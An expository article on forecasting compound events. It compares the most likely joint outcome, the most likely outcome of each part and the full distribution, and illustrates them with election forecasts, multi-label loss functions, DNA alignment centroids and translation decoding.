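# Forecasting compound events: the most likely joint outcome, the most likely outcome of each part, or the full distribution

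## Three ways to report a forecast with several parts

A compound event has several parts, each with an uncertain result. Examples are a national election, which consists of many separate contests, and a parliamentary vote together with the bond market's reaction to it. A forecaster, whether a person, a statistical model or an AI system, can report the most likely result of each part, the single most likely combination, or a probability for every combination. These reports often differ, and the most likely results of the parts can form a combination that cannot happen.

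Take an invented case. A parliament is about to vote on a budget, and a forecaster wants to predict both the vote and the next day's move in government bond yields (a yield is the annual return that a bond pays at its current price). The budget passes or fails. Yields fall, stay unchanged or rise. That makes six combinations, and the forecaster thinks only three of them are possible:

| | Yields fall | Yields unchanged | Yields rise | Total |
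|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget passes | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Budget fails | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1 |

Each complete combination of results is a joint outcome, and the six numbers in the body of the table make up the joint distribution. The totals are marginal probabilities. Each is the probability of one part's result, whatever the other parts do. The budget passes with probability 0.32 + 0.28 + 0 = 0.60 and fails with probability 0.40. Each column has only one entry above zero, so the marginal probabilities for yields are 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40.

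The mode of a distribution is its most likely value. The mode for the vote alone is "passes", with probability 0.60, and the mode for yields alone is "rise", with probability 0.40. These part-by-part modes are correct when read separately, but read as a single scenario they describe a budget that passes and yields that rise, a combination with probability 0.

The joint mode is the most likely joint outcome. Here it is "fails, yields rise", at 0.40, even though the forecaster thinks the budget is more likely to pass than fail. This happens because the 0.60 for passing is split between "fall" and "unchanged", while the 0.40 for failing is all on "yields rise". The joint mode therefore depends on how finely the forecaster divides the outcomes. If the forecaster merges "fall" and "unchanged" into "yields do not rise", the joint mode becomes "passes, yields do not rise", at 0.60, without any change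 in the forecaster's beliefs.

The third option is to report the whole table of probabilities. A reader can quickly work out the part-by-part modes and the joint mode from the table, but can't recover the table from those modes, because many different tables share them.

Stated probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A forecaster who gives 0.60 to the budget passing, 0.32 to it passing with yields down and 0.40 to it passing with yields up is incoherent, because the last two add up to 0.72, which is more than 0.60. Readers can check this before the vote, but they need to know outcomes to check calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it puts at 10% happen about 10% of the time, the events it puts at 60% happen about 60% of the time, and so on. Ebanks, Katz and King (2026), in *ElectIt*, their public forecast of US congressional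 races, stress that testing calibration takes many events and that no single election can settle it. They also point out that a model that makes no mistakes was underconfident. A calibrated forecaster with many close races should expect some of its favourites to lose.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it states the probabilities it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, which Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, computes by squaring the difference between the stated probability and 1 if the event happened, or 0 if it did not. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a set of probabilities that depend on the text so far. The rule for choosing tokens, such as greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely one, can therefore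 affect which combination of outcomes the answer names.

### The favourites and the seat count in the 2026 Senate race

The budget example uses numbers chosen to make the gap as wide as possible, with zero probability on the combination of each part's most likely outcome. Published forecasts show smaller gaps.

Call the Map's *Senate forecast* (2026) covered the 35 US Senate races on the ballot that November. In its edition of 31 October, three days before the vote, the part-by-part modes gave the Democrats a 53 to 47 majority, the result if every favourite won. The site also ran 100,000 joint simulations, each of which drew a result for all the races together and then counted seats. The median was a 51 to 49 Democratic majority. Exactly 51 Democratic seats came up in 9.9% of the runs, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from 46 to 56. Five days earlier, the race-by-race calls had given the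 Democrats 52 seats, and the median was also 51.

Counting favourites treats a race at 55% the same as a race at 99%, as a seat won. The expected number of seats is the sum of the probabilities, so the first race contributes 0.55 and the second 0.99. On 31 October the Democrats' expected number was 51.3, compared with 53 from counting favourites, because in the average simulation they lost 1.7 more of the races in which they were favourites than they won of the races in which they were not. Such a gap appears whenever one party is narrowly ahead in more of the close contests than the other, even if the races are not linked.

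A joint outcome of the Senate election is a complete map, with a named winner in each of the 35 states. "51 to 49" is a seat count rather than the joint mode, because its 9.9% combines every map in which Democrats end up with 51 seats. The most likely map need not have the most likely seat count. If a party has a 0.6 chance in each of three independent races, the most likely map is the one in which it wins all three as the favourite, at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. But the most likely count is two wins, at 0.432, because three different maps produce it, each with probability 0.144. The Senate figures therefore show a mismatch between the list of favourites and the distribution of seat totals, but they don't show which map was most likely.

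### The most common map of 2024

A presidential election better illustrates how the most likely joint outcome can differ from the list of favourites, because few enough states are uncertain to count every map. In late September 2024, when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump were nearly level, Nate Silver's *The 128 paths to the White House* examined the seven states likely to decide the result. Seven states with two possible winners each give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In 70,000 simulations of Silver's model, the most common combination came up 15,273 times (21.8%) and the rarest twice. If all 128 had been equally likely, each would have come up about 547 times.

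At that point, Harris had usually led the polls in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin and was doing well in Nevada, while Trump had usually led in Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina. Picking the favourite in each state would therefore have given Harris four states and Trump three. But in the most common map in the simulations, which accounted for the 15,273 runs, Harris won all seven states, and a Trump sweep came second with 13,912 runs (NewsOne, 2024). A New York Sun report, quoted in the blog post *Harris is poised to win all seven key swing states* (Legal Schnauzer, 2024), gives the same two counts and the same four-to-three division of leads. A few days later, McKown-Dawson (2024) wrote on Silver's own site, in *Should Kamala Harris gamble on a Blue Florida?*, that sweeps by either candidate happened fairly often in the simulations.

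So the joint mode gave Harris three states in which she was behind. Together the two sweeps made up 41.7% of the runs, although neither matched the polls. (Trump went on to win all seven.)

### Why shared errors make sweeps common

The explanation is that polling errors in different states are correlated. If pollsters in one state reach too few of a candidate's supporters, pollsters in other states are probably making the same mistake, because they use similar methods on similar populations. The Hill (2024) cited data analyst Harry Enten, who found that polls in key swing states have been off by an average of 3.4 percentage points since 1972 and that one candidate tends to beat the polls in most of those states at once. No lead in the seven states was larger than 2 points, so an average error in the same direction everywhere was enough to erase all of one candidate's leads.

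A rough calculation shows the effect. It assumes that Harris leads by exactly one point in four states, that Trump leads by exactly one point in three, and that polling errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.4 points. The leader in each state then wins it with probability 0.593. We can compare two assumptions about the errors, first that a single error applies to all seven states, and second that each state's error is independent.

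| Map | One shared error | Seven separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every poll leader wins (four to three) | 18.6% | 2.6% |
| Harris wins all seven | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| Trump wins all seven | 40.7% | 0.6% |
| The other 125 maps together | 0% | 96.0% |

With a shared error, only three outcomes are possible. Harris wins all seven states if the error favours her by more than a point, Trump wins all seven if it favours him by more than a point, and otherwise the result matches the polled map. With separate errors, the polled map is the most likely of the 128 possible maps, though its probability is only 2.6%, and sweeps are rare. The marginal probabilities are the same in both columns, so the joint mode differs only because of how the states' errors are correlated. A list of favourites doesn't show that correlation, even if it gives the correct probability for each one.

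Real errors fall somewhere between the two columns, which is consistent with each sweep occurring in roughly 20% of Silver's runs. Silver says the model allows for an error in the same direction everywhere but makes regional errors more likely. Michigan and Wisconsin tend to move together, as do Georgia and North Carolina. These regional patterns also explain why some of the very rare maps are so rare. In McKown-Dawson's example of a really surprising map, Harris loses Pennsylvania and Michigan but wins Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina, which would require large regional errors in opposite directions.

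The same mechanism affected forecasts of the 2026 Senate, mostly by widening the range of possible totals. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats*, found that Democrats would hold 54 seats if every poll leader won. But four of the Democrats' seven leads in Republican-held seats were under 3 points and two more were under 4, and the polls had underestimated Republicans across states in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Two weeks earlier, Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, had applied a typical national miss of 3.7 points, plus some noise in each state, to the polling averages. Depending on the direction of the miss, Democrats could end up with 47 to 56 seats.

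*Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Democrats ended up with 56 seats, by the Associated Press count. Call the Map's favourites added up to 53, and its median was 51, with 56 at the very top of its 80% range. The favourites' total came closer, but that would be a poor argument for counting favourites, because the median would have been closer if the polls had missed by as much in the other direction.

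Call the Map's *Prediction game results* (2026) reports that the favourite in the site's own forecast won 442 of 473 scored races for the House, the Senate and governorships (93%). Combined into one map of the election, those picks were wrong in 31 places. Even a forecaster with well-calibrated probabilities should expect a number of misses across that many races.

### When the first two reports agree

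The part-by-part modes and the joint mode must agree when the parts are independent, and they often agree even when the parts are not. The full table can still contain information that neither provides. On 2 November 2026, Call the Map's *2026 Midterm Forecast, Polls & Maps* (2026) published a joint distribution for control of the two chambers of Congress. The last column below shows the products of the marginal probabilities, which would be the joint probabilities if control of the two chambers were independent.

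| Joint outcome | Published probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats win both | 60% | 51% |
| Democrats win the House only | 23% | 32% |
| Democrats win the Senate only | 2% | 11% |
| Republicans win both | 15% | 6% |

The marginals are 60 + 23 = 83% for a Democratic House and 60 + 2 = 62% for a Democratic Senate. A Democratic win is the most likely outcome in each chamber, and Democrats winning both is the most likely joint outcome, at 60%. Either report would have been enough for a reader who only wanted the likeliest result, and Democrats did win both chambers. But neither report would have included the probability that Republicans held both, which a company worried about that outcome would have needed. If the company had multiplied the marginal probabilities of a Republican House (17%) and a Republican Senate (38%), it would have put the risk at about 6%, less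 than half of the published 15%.

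## Choosing a report by what each kind of error costs

A company that loses money only if Republicans hold both chambers of Congress and a newspaper that wants to call each chamber correctly need different reports from the same forecast, because the same error can be worse for one than for the other. Decision theory's standard rule is to choose the report with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of how bad the report would be under each joint outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If P(y) is the probability of joint outcome y, and L(h, y) is the loss from having reported h when y happens, the expected loss of h is the sum of P(y) × L(h, y) over all y. Statisticians call the choice with the lowest expected loss the Bayes act.

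The rule gives no answer until someone specifies how much each kind of error matters. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses simulated forecasts of a volatile asset value to show that the ranking of forecasters depends on the error measure. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast their true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly smaller average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the smallest average error relative to the forecast (0.87 against the statistician's 0.97). A fourth forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew the error measure in advance, gave a different number for each measure and beat all three on both, with an absolute error of 0.86 and a relative error of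 0.75. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a single-valued forecast should either announce the error measure beforehand or name the feature they want, such as the mean. "Tell us the most likely outcome" is therefore a poor request for a compound event, because it could mean the most likely joint outcome or the most likely outcome of each part.

### Counting wrong parts, or counting any error as failure

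Hamming loss is the share of a report's parts that are wrong. Subset 0/1 loss is 0 if every part is right and 1 otherwise, so one wrong part counts as much as all of them being wrong. Both are common in research on multi-label classification, in which a program predicts which of several labels apply to an item, such as the topics of a news article. Each label is a part with two possible results, yes and no.

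The part-by-part modes minimise expected Hamming loss. To see why, suppose there are m parts and the report gives the result h₁ for the first, h₂ for the second, and so on. The expected number of correct parts is

P(part 1 is h₁) + P(part 2 is h₂) + … + P(part m is hₘ).

This holds even if the parts depend on each other, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each term contains only one entry of the report, so the forecaster can maximise the terms one at a time by entering the most likely result for each part.

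Under subset 0/1 loss, the expected loss of a report h is the probability that some other outcome happens, 1 − P(h), which is lowest when h is the joint mode. Dependence between the parts matters here because P(h) is a joint probability.

The budget example has six possible reports:

| Report | Parts right on average (of 2) | Expected Hamming loss | Wholly right | Expected subset 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
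| Passes, rise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Passes, fall | 0.92 | 0.54 | 32% | 0.68 |
| Passes, unchanged | 0.88 | 0.56 | 28% | 0.72 |
| Fails, rise | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Fails, fall | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Fails, unchanged | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0% | 1.00 |

"Passes, rise" always gets exactly one part right (the vote if the budget passes, yields if it fails), so it averages 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.0 correct part. "Fails, rise" gets both parts right 40% of the time and both wrong 60% of the time, so it averages 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.8. A forecaster paid for each correct part should report "passes, rise", even though that combination can't happen. If the forecaster is paid only when both parts are correct, "fails, rise" is the best report.

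*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) applies the same rule to language models. The method samples several answers to a question, converts each into a structured form such as a set of items, and computes the answer with the lowest expected loss under the sampled distribution. If only an exact match counts, this is the most frequent answer. Under Hamming loss, it is the set of items that appear in at least half of the samples. Across question answering, summarisation and translation, these answers were better than those from standard methods such as beam search, which builds several likely texts in parallel and keeps the most probable.

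Tomov and colleagues count it as an advantage that the computed answer need not match any of the samples, and it is one if each wrong part adds a fixed penalty. But if a model's sampled answers about the budget followed the proportions in the table, taking the most common result for each part would produce "passes, rise", a combination that none of the samples contained. A reader who wanted a possible scenario would be better off with any one of the samples.

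### When the two reports agree

*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) gives two conditions. If either holds, combining the most likely outcome of each part gives the most likely joint outcome, apart from ties.

If the parts are independent, the probability of a joint outcome is the product of the marginal probabilities of its results. The forecaster can choose each factor separately, so the product is largest when each part takes its most likely result.

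The reports also agree if the joint mode has a probability of at least 0.5. Whenever the joint mode happens, each of its results happens too, so each has a marginal probability of at least 0.5. The other possible results for the same part share the remaining probability, which is at most 0.5, so none of them can be more likely. This holds for parts with any number of results. It is why the two reports had to agree in the forecast for control of Congress, where Democrats winning both chambers had a probability of 60%.

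Neither condition is necessary. Suppose two yes/no parts have a probability of 0.4 for "no, no" and 0.2 for each of the other three combinations. Each part has a 0.6 probability of "no", so both reports are "no, no". Yet the joint mode has a probability below 0.5, and the parts are dependent, since independence would give "no, no" a probability of 0.36.

A reader who has only the marginal probabilities can sometimes still tell that the reports agree. Let e₁ be the probability that the report is wrong about the first part, e₂ the probability that it is wrong about the second, and so on. The report fails to be wholly right only if at least one part is wrong, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

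P(all parts right) ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ).

Dembczyński and colleagues prove the same inequality in terms of losses. The expected subset 0/1 loss of any report is at least its expected Hamming loss and at most m times that.

If ten parts each have a most likely result with a probability of 96%, the error probabilities add up to 0.4. The list of those results is therefore entirely right at least 60% of the time, however the parts depend on each other. Since 60% is more than half, that list must also be the joint mode. At 90% each, the errors add up to 1 and the lower bound falls to 0, although the list would be entirely right about 35% of the time if the parts were independent. In the budget example, the errors are 0.40 for the vote and 0.60 for yields, so the bound is also 0, and the list's actual probability of being entirely right is 0 too.

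### What the wrong report can cost

The regret of a report is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any report could achieve. Dembczyński and colleagues calculated how large regret can get when each part has two possible outcomes and the forecaster knows the joint distribution perfectly but reports the wrong mode (the joint mode instead of the mode of each part, or the reverse).

When a reader needs the whole combination to be right, reporting the mode of each part instead of the joint mode can raise the expected subset 0/1 loss by almost 0.5. Suppose two firms are bidding for one contract. Each has a 49% chance of winning, and there is a 2% chance that the buyer cancels. The parts are whether firm A wins and whether firm B wins, and the most likely answer to each is no, at 51%. The part-by-part report is therefore that neither firm wins, which is right 2% of the time. Naming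 either firm as the winner would be right 49% of the time, so the regret is 0.47. Making cancellation less likely moves the regret closer to 0.5. The regret can't reach 0.5, because the two reports agree whenever the joint mode has a probability of 0.5 or more, and when they disagree the regret can't exceed the joint mode's probability. In the budget example the regret is 0.40.

Reporting the joint mode to someone who counts wrong parts can be worse. With m parts, and m above 3, the regret in Hamming loss can come arbitrarily close to (m − 2)/(m + 2). Suppose a party is contesting four seats, and six outcomes each have a probability of about one sixth. The party loses all four, wins all four, or loses exactly one, which can happen in four ways. If losing all four is very slightly more likely than each of the others, it is the joint mode, but the party has about a two-thirds chance of winning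 each seat. "Loses all four" therefore gets about two thirds of the seats wrong on average, while "wins all four" gets about one third wrong. The difference is about one third, which is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2). With ten seats, the same construction gives a regret of about two thirds, and with 98 seats about 0.96, because the party still loses at most one seat in every outcome except the joint mode.

These are extreme cases, and two reports can differ in every part without the choice mattering much. *A flexible class of dependence-aware multi-label loss functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes/no parts. Three noes have a probability of 1/4, and the four combinations with at least two yeses have 3/16 each, so the joint mode is three noes. Each part is a yes with probability 9/16, so the part-by-part modes are three yeses. Reporting three yeses instead of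 three noes raises the expected subset 0/1 loss by only 1/16, and reporting three noes instead of three yeses raises the expected Hamming loss by only 1/8.

The gaps in real data also seem to be far smaller than the worst cases. Dembczyński and colleagues tested several methods on a dataset of yeast genes, each of which can have any of 14 functions. Predicting each function separately got 19.8% of the individual predictions wrong and made at least one mistake on 84.1% of the genes. A method that treated each complete set of functions as a single answer got 21.0% of the individual predictions wrong but made a mistake on only 75.1% of the genes. The differences were about 0.01 in Hamming loss and 0.09 in subset 0/1 loss, compared with theoretical limits of 0.75 and 0.5 for 14 parts. On two of their four datasets, the same algorithms did well on both losses. *MLCBART* (2026), which tests a newer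 method for modelling labels jointly, also found that separate predictions generally did better on Hamming loss, while joint methods did better at getting the whole set right.

The theory may also not transfer to forecasters who have to learn the probabilities. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, point out that the worst-case results assume a known distribution and no limits on what the model can represent. In practice, when there are few labels, algorithms trained to minimise Hamming loss often match or beat algorithms trained directly on subset accuracy, even when they are judged on subset accuracy. Their explanation is that training on Hamming loss gives a guarantee for Hamming loss that doesn't depend on the number of labels. It also implies a guarantee for subset loss, which weakens at most in proportion to the number of labels and so is still fairly good when there are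 few.

So someone with little data and only a few parts can't assume that a model built to find the joint mode will find it more often. This doesn't justify forecasting "passes, rise", because the forecaster in that example already knows the probabilities and more data wouldn't help.

### Costs between the extremes

Hüllermeier and colleagues argue that Hamming loss and subset 0/1 loss are both too extreme for many purposes. When most labels are absent from most items, a program that always answers "no" can have a low Hamming loss. Subset 0/1 loss is the same for one mistake as for twenty, and when there are many parts, almost every report contains a mistake and so counts as wrong. They propose a family of losses that assign a value to getting each group of parts entirely right. The loss is Hamming loss if a group's value is proportional to its size, and subset 0/1 loss if only the complete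 group has any value.

A reader who cares about both kinds of error can put weight w on subset 0/1 loss and 1 − w on Hamming loss. From the table, the expected loss is then 0.50 + 0.50w for "passes, rise", 0.54 + 0.14w for "passes, fall", and 0.60 for "fails, rise" at every w. "Passes, rise" has the lowest expected loss if w is below 1/9, and "fails, rise" has the lowest if w is above 3/7. Between these values the best report is "passes, fall", which is neither the joint mode nor the list of part-by-part modes. It gets 0.92 of the two parts right on average and, unlike "passes, rise", it can occur.

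Minimising Hamming loss over only the possible outcomes also gives "passes, fall". *A generalized risk approach to path inference based on hidden Markov models* (Lember and Koloydenko, 2010) studies this kind of restriction for sequences. A hidden Markov model infers a chain of unobserved states from noisy data, for example which stretches of a DNA sequence belong to genes. Choosing the most likely state at each position maximises the expected number of correct states, but the resulting sequence can contain a step that the model forbids. In one of the paper's examples, with real data and six states, this method and the most likely complete sequence differed by more than 13% in accuracy. Restricting the choice to possible sequences removes the forbidden steps, though Lember and Koloydenko found that the result could still have a very low probability. An older suggestion is to maximise the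 expected number of correct neighbouring pairs. In their experiments, this often produced an impossible sequence even when the position-by-position method had produced a possible one.

The F-measure is widely used to score yes/no parts when the yeses matter most. It equals twice the number of correctly predicted yeses, divided by the sum of the number of yeses in the report and the number that occur. It is 1 for a perfect report and 0 for a report with no correct yes, except that it counts as 1 when no yeses are predicted and none occur. Correct noes add nothing to the score, so it suits a question like "which of these firms will default?", where most answers are no.

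Suppose exactly one of three firms will default, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each firm is more likely to survive than not, so the part-by-part modes give no defaults, which is impossible and has an F-measure of 0. The joint mode is that only the first firm defaults, with an expected F-measure of 0.4. Naming the first two firms raises this to 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.47, and naming all three gives the highest value, 2/4 = 0.5. It is also impossible for all three to default, but naming them all makes sense as a watch list because the list is certain to include the firm that fails, and the two extra names reduce the score only moderately.

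Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, show that marginal probabilities aren't enough to find the best report under the F-measure. They give two distributions over four parts with the same marginals, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In one, exactly one part is always a yes, and the best report is a yes for the first part alone. In the other, every part is a no with probability 0.5, and the best report is four noes. But a forecaster doesn't need the whole joint distribution, because m² + 1 probabilities are enough for m parts. One is the probability that every part is a no. The others are, for each part and each total from 1 to m, the probability that the part is a yes and the number of yeses equals that total. With 20 parts, that is 401 probabilities, compared with 2²⁰ (about a million) for the joint distribution.

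Reporting the part-by-part modes instead can lower the expected F-measure by up to 0.5. Reporting the joint mode can lower it by up to 0.87 with ten parts, and this worst-case loss approaches 1 as the number of parts grows. But in the experiments by Waegeman and colleagues, no method consistently did best, partly because their exact method requires estimating more quantities than the approximate ones do.

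### Which report suits which reader

The part-by-part modes suit a reader who acts on one part, or on several parts separately. *DisCTI* (2026), for example, sends warnings about cyber threats to the economic sectors they concern. Its evaluation uses the share of correct sector assignments because each decision to send a warning is acted on independently. A bank that correctly receives a warning is unaffected if a hospital receives one by mistake.

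Even this reader may not want the mode, because the two errors on a part can do different amounts of harm. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, states the general rule for a weighted version of Hamming loss. Let the penalty be τ for a false alarm and 1 − τ for a miss, and let p be the probability that the event happens. The expected penalty is τ(1 − p) for predicting the event and (1 − τ)p for not predicting it, so predicting it minimizes the expected penalty when p is at least τ. The threshold is 0.5 only if the penalties are equal. For a firm that would lose four times as much from an unexpected budget failure as from preparing for one that doesn't come, τ is 0.2. The budget fails with probability 0.40, so the firm should prepare for failure, although passing is more likely. To make this choice, the firm needs the marginal probability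 as well as the mode.

The joint mode suits a planner who has to work from one scenario and gains little if only part of it is right. It always describes something that can happen, and no other scenario is more likely to be completely right. Automated driving shows most clearly the danger of using part-by-part forecasts here. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts in which each vehicle's predicted path is accurate individually, but two of the vehicles cross an intersection at the same moment and would collide. A car that plans around such a forecast may brake much too hard or choose an unsafe manoeuvre. Scores computed for each road user separately can hide these contradictions (*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, a 2025 review), so a forecaster could do well on the usual tests and still be useless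 to the planner.

If readers face different decisions, or the forecaster doesn't know what those decisions are, the full joint distribution is the safest report because each reader can apply the expected-cost rule to their own costs. A finance ministry might postpone a bond sale only if yields are more likely than not to rise. Yields rise in both modes, but the probability of a rise is 0.40, so the ministry should go ahead with the sale. The company that loses money only if Republicans hold both chambers needs the joint probability of that outcome.

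Publishing probabilities doesn't guarantee that they serve every reader. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) studied repeated forecasts of yes/no events for readers whose aims the forecaster doesn't know. They proved that optimising for one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee low regret for every reader. They proposed judging the forecaster by its largest regret under any bounded scoring rule, and gave a method that keeps this largest regret small over time.

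The full distribution is also the hardest report to produce. The 35 Senate races of 2026 have more than 34 billion possible combinations of winners. Some groups of readers need much less. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of drivers choosing routes through a road network. They have different destinations and weigh delays, tolls and scenery differently, but each driver's score for a route is the sum of their scores for its segments. One set of congestion forecasts, with a value for each segment, can serve all of them, and the time needed to compute it grows only in proportion to the number of drivers. But a driver's chance of missing a flight depends on whether several segments jam on the same day, and separate forecasts for the segments don't contain that information.

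## When the most likely joint outcome is itself rare

When a forecast has many parts, the most likely joint outcome is usually improbable, even if each of its parts is likely. For example, if a project has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of going as expected, the most likely joint outcome is that all ten go as expected, but the probability of this is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Every other joint outcome is at most a quarter as likely as all ten steps succeeding. For example, the probability that only step four fails is 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.027. But exactly one step can fail in ten ways, with a total probability of 27%, and exactly two can fail in 45 ways, with a total of 30%. A planner should therefore expect about two failures without knowing which steps will fail. With 20 steps, the chance of no failures falls to about 1%.

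The 11% also holds when the steps aren't independent, as long as each has a 0.8 chance of going as expected given that all the earlier ones did. Someone writing a scenario thinks about what happens next in roughly this way.

The joint mode can also look very different from a typical outcome. Suppose each of 100 pixels is independently black with probability 0.51 and white with probability 0.49. The most likely image is entirely black, with a probability of 0.51¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. Any particular image with 49 white pixels is about a seventh as likely, but there are about 10²⁹ such images. About 96% of the time, the image has between 39 and 59 white pixels, so a typical image is about half white.

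Because the pixels are independent, choosing the most likely color for each one also gives an all-black image. This report gets the most pixels right on average, 51, compared with about 50 for an image that is half white. It is therefore optimal under both Hamming loss (the share of parts that are wrong) and subset 0/1 loss, but it gives a false idea of what the image will look like. The number of white pixels, whose most likely value is 49, gives a better idea. Senate forecasters do something similar when they publish a distribution of seat totals.

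### The centroid and its credibility limit

Biologists face this problem when they align DNA sequences. An alignment pairs positions in one sequence with the corresponding positions in another. Each possible pair is one part of the outcome, and is either in the alignment or not. In *Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment*, Webb-Robertson, McCue and Lawrence (2008) aligned 20 human genes and the DNA just before them with their rodent counterparts. The most likely alignments had probabilities between 10⁻³⁷ and 10⁻²⁴⁹.

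They recommend the centroid instead, which is the alignment that differs from the others in the fewest pairs on average, with each alternative weighted by its probability. It minimises expected Hamming loss. If every combination of parts is possible, the centroid consists of the most likely value of each part. For an alignment, that means every pair with a probability above 0.5.

If only some combinations are valid, the list of each part's most likely outcome may not be one of them. The centroid is then the valid combination with the lowest expected Hamming loss, which in the budget example is "passes, yields fall".

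In many biological problems the restriction makes no difference. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* (Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues, 2011) gives a condition under which the part-by-part list is always valid. One example is RNA folding, in which a strand folds back on itself and its bases pair up, each with at most one other. If two pairs each have a probability above 0.5, their probabilities add up to more than 1, so some possible structure must contain both, and they can't conflict. The budget example has no such guarantee because the probabilities of "passes" (0.60) and "yields rise" (0.40) add up to exactly 1, so the two might never happen together.

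The argument works for rules that forbid two yeses from occurring together, but not for a rule that requires at least one yes. That is why combining the most likely outcome for each of the three firms gave an impossible result when exactly one had to default. The guarantee is also lost if a biologist cares more about finding true pairs than avoiding false ones. Hamada and colleagues lower the threshold below 0.5 in that case. Pairs above the threshold can then conflict, so the program may have to search for the best valid structure.

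A centroid can still be a poor summary, so Webb-Robertson and colleagues propose reporting a credibility limit with it. The 95% limit is the smallest number of differences from the centroid that covers 95% of the probability. To estimate it, they draw 1,000 alignments in proportion to their probabilities, rank them by distance from the centroid, and take the distance that 95% of them don't exceed. A small limit means that the outcome is very likely to resemble the centroid.

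For the ten-step project, the 95% limit around "all ten go as expected" is four steps. For the all-black image, it is 57 of the 100 pixels. A typical half-white image would have a limit of 58, so choosing a more natural-looking image would not give a better summary, because the outcomes are too varied for any one of them to represent the rest.

In the DNA comparison, Webb-Robertson and colleagues expressed the limits as a share of the largest possible distance. For the stretches before the genes, the limits ranged from 29% to 91% around the centroid and from 37% to almost 100% around the most likely alignment. The centroid had the smaller limit in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and in 11 of them the gap was more than 600 base pairs. But the centroid's limit was still above 50% in 17 comparisons, so it was not a good summary either. For the genes themselves, which have changed little in evolution,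 both limits were small and nearly equal.

These limits measure how widely the model spreads its probability but don't show whether it is right. Webb-Robertson and colleagues cite some evidence on accuracy from a 1995 comparison by Miyazawa, in which centroid alignments usually predicted proteins' measured structures better than the most likely alignments did.

A centroid is least useful when the possible outcomes form separate clusters. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) illustrates how the answer with the lowest expected loss can lie between clusters, where there is little probability. The forecast for the seven swing states in 2024 is close to this case. If all seven states share one polling error, the polled four-to-three map is the centroid because it lies between the two sweeps, but there is an 81.4% chance of a sweep, which would make the map wrong in at least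 three states. For such cases, Webb-Robertson and colleagues suggest giving one summary for each cluster and measuring the credibility limit from the nearest summary. If both sweeps were reported, there would be an 81.4% chance that one of them matched the result in every state.

### The most likely translation

In machine translation, the joint outcome is a whole sentence and the parts are its words. For years, the standard method was to search for the model's most likely translation, usually with beam search. Researchers had noticed that better searches often produced worse translations, and in 2019 Stahlberg and Byrne found that in many cases the most likely translation was an empty string.

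Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the fault lay largely in searching for the mode, and less in the models. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, then sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from the model's probabilities. On the usual test texts, the distinct translations in each sample together accounted for an average of only 7% to 9% of the probability for German, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data. For 87% of the Sinhala sentences, all 1,000 English translations were different.

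Beam search's output was also rare. For Nepali and Sinhala, it appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 5% to 8% of the test sentences. When the empty string appeared in a set of 1,000, it seldom appeared more than once. It can still be the mode because there is only one way to write nothing, while the probability of a good translation is divided among many possible wordings. For the same reason, the joint mode contains "budget fails" rather than "budget passes", though there the probability is split only two ways.

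Eikema and Aziz concluded that the most likely translations had so little probability that the mode was "essentially arbitrary". But the random samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, so the distribution contained useful information that its mode didn't. The systems were small and specialised, so the percentages may not apply to current language models.

### Choosing the answer most like the others

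Their alternative was minimum-Bayes-risk decoding, an older method that generalises the centroid by replacing Hamming distance with any measure of similarity. The program draws a set of translations from the model, compares each with all the others, and chooses the one with the highest average similarity. If y₁ to y_S are the S sampled translations and u(y, h) measures how well translation h matches y, the program picks the h that maximises

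(u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)) / S.

An empty string scores badly here even if it is the most likely single translation, because it resembles none of the others.

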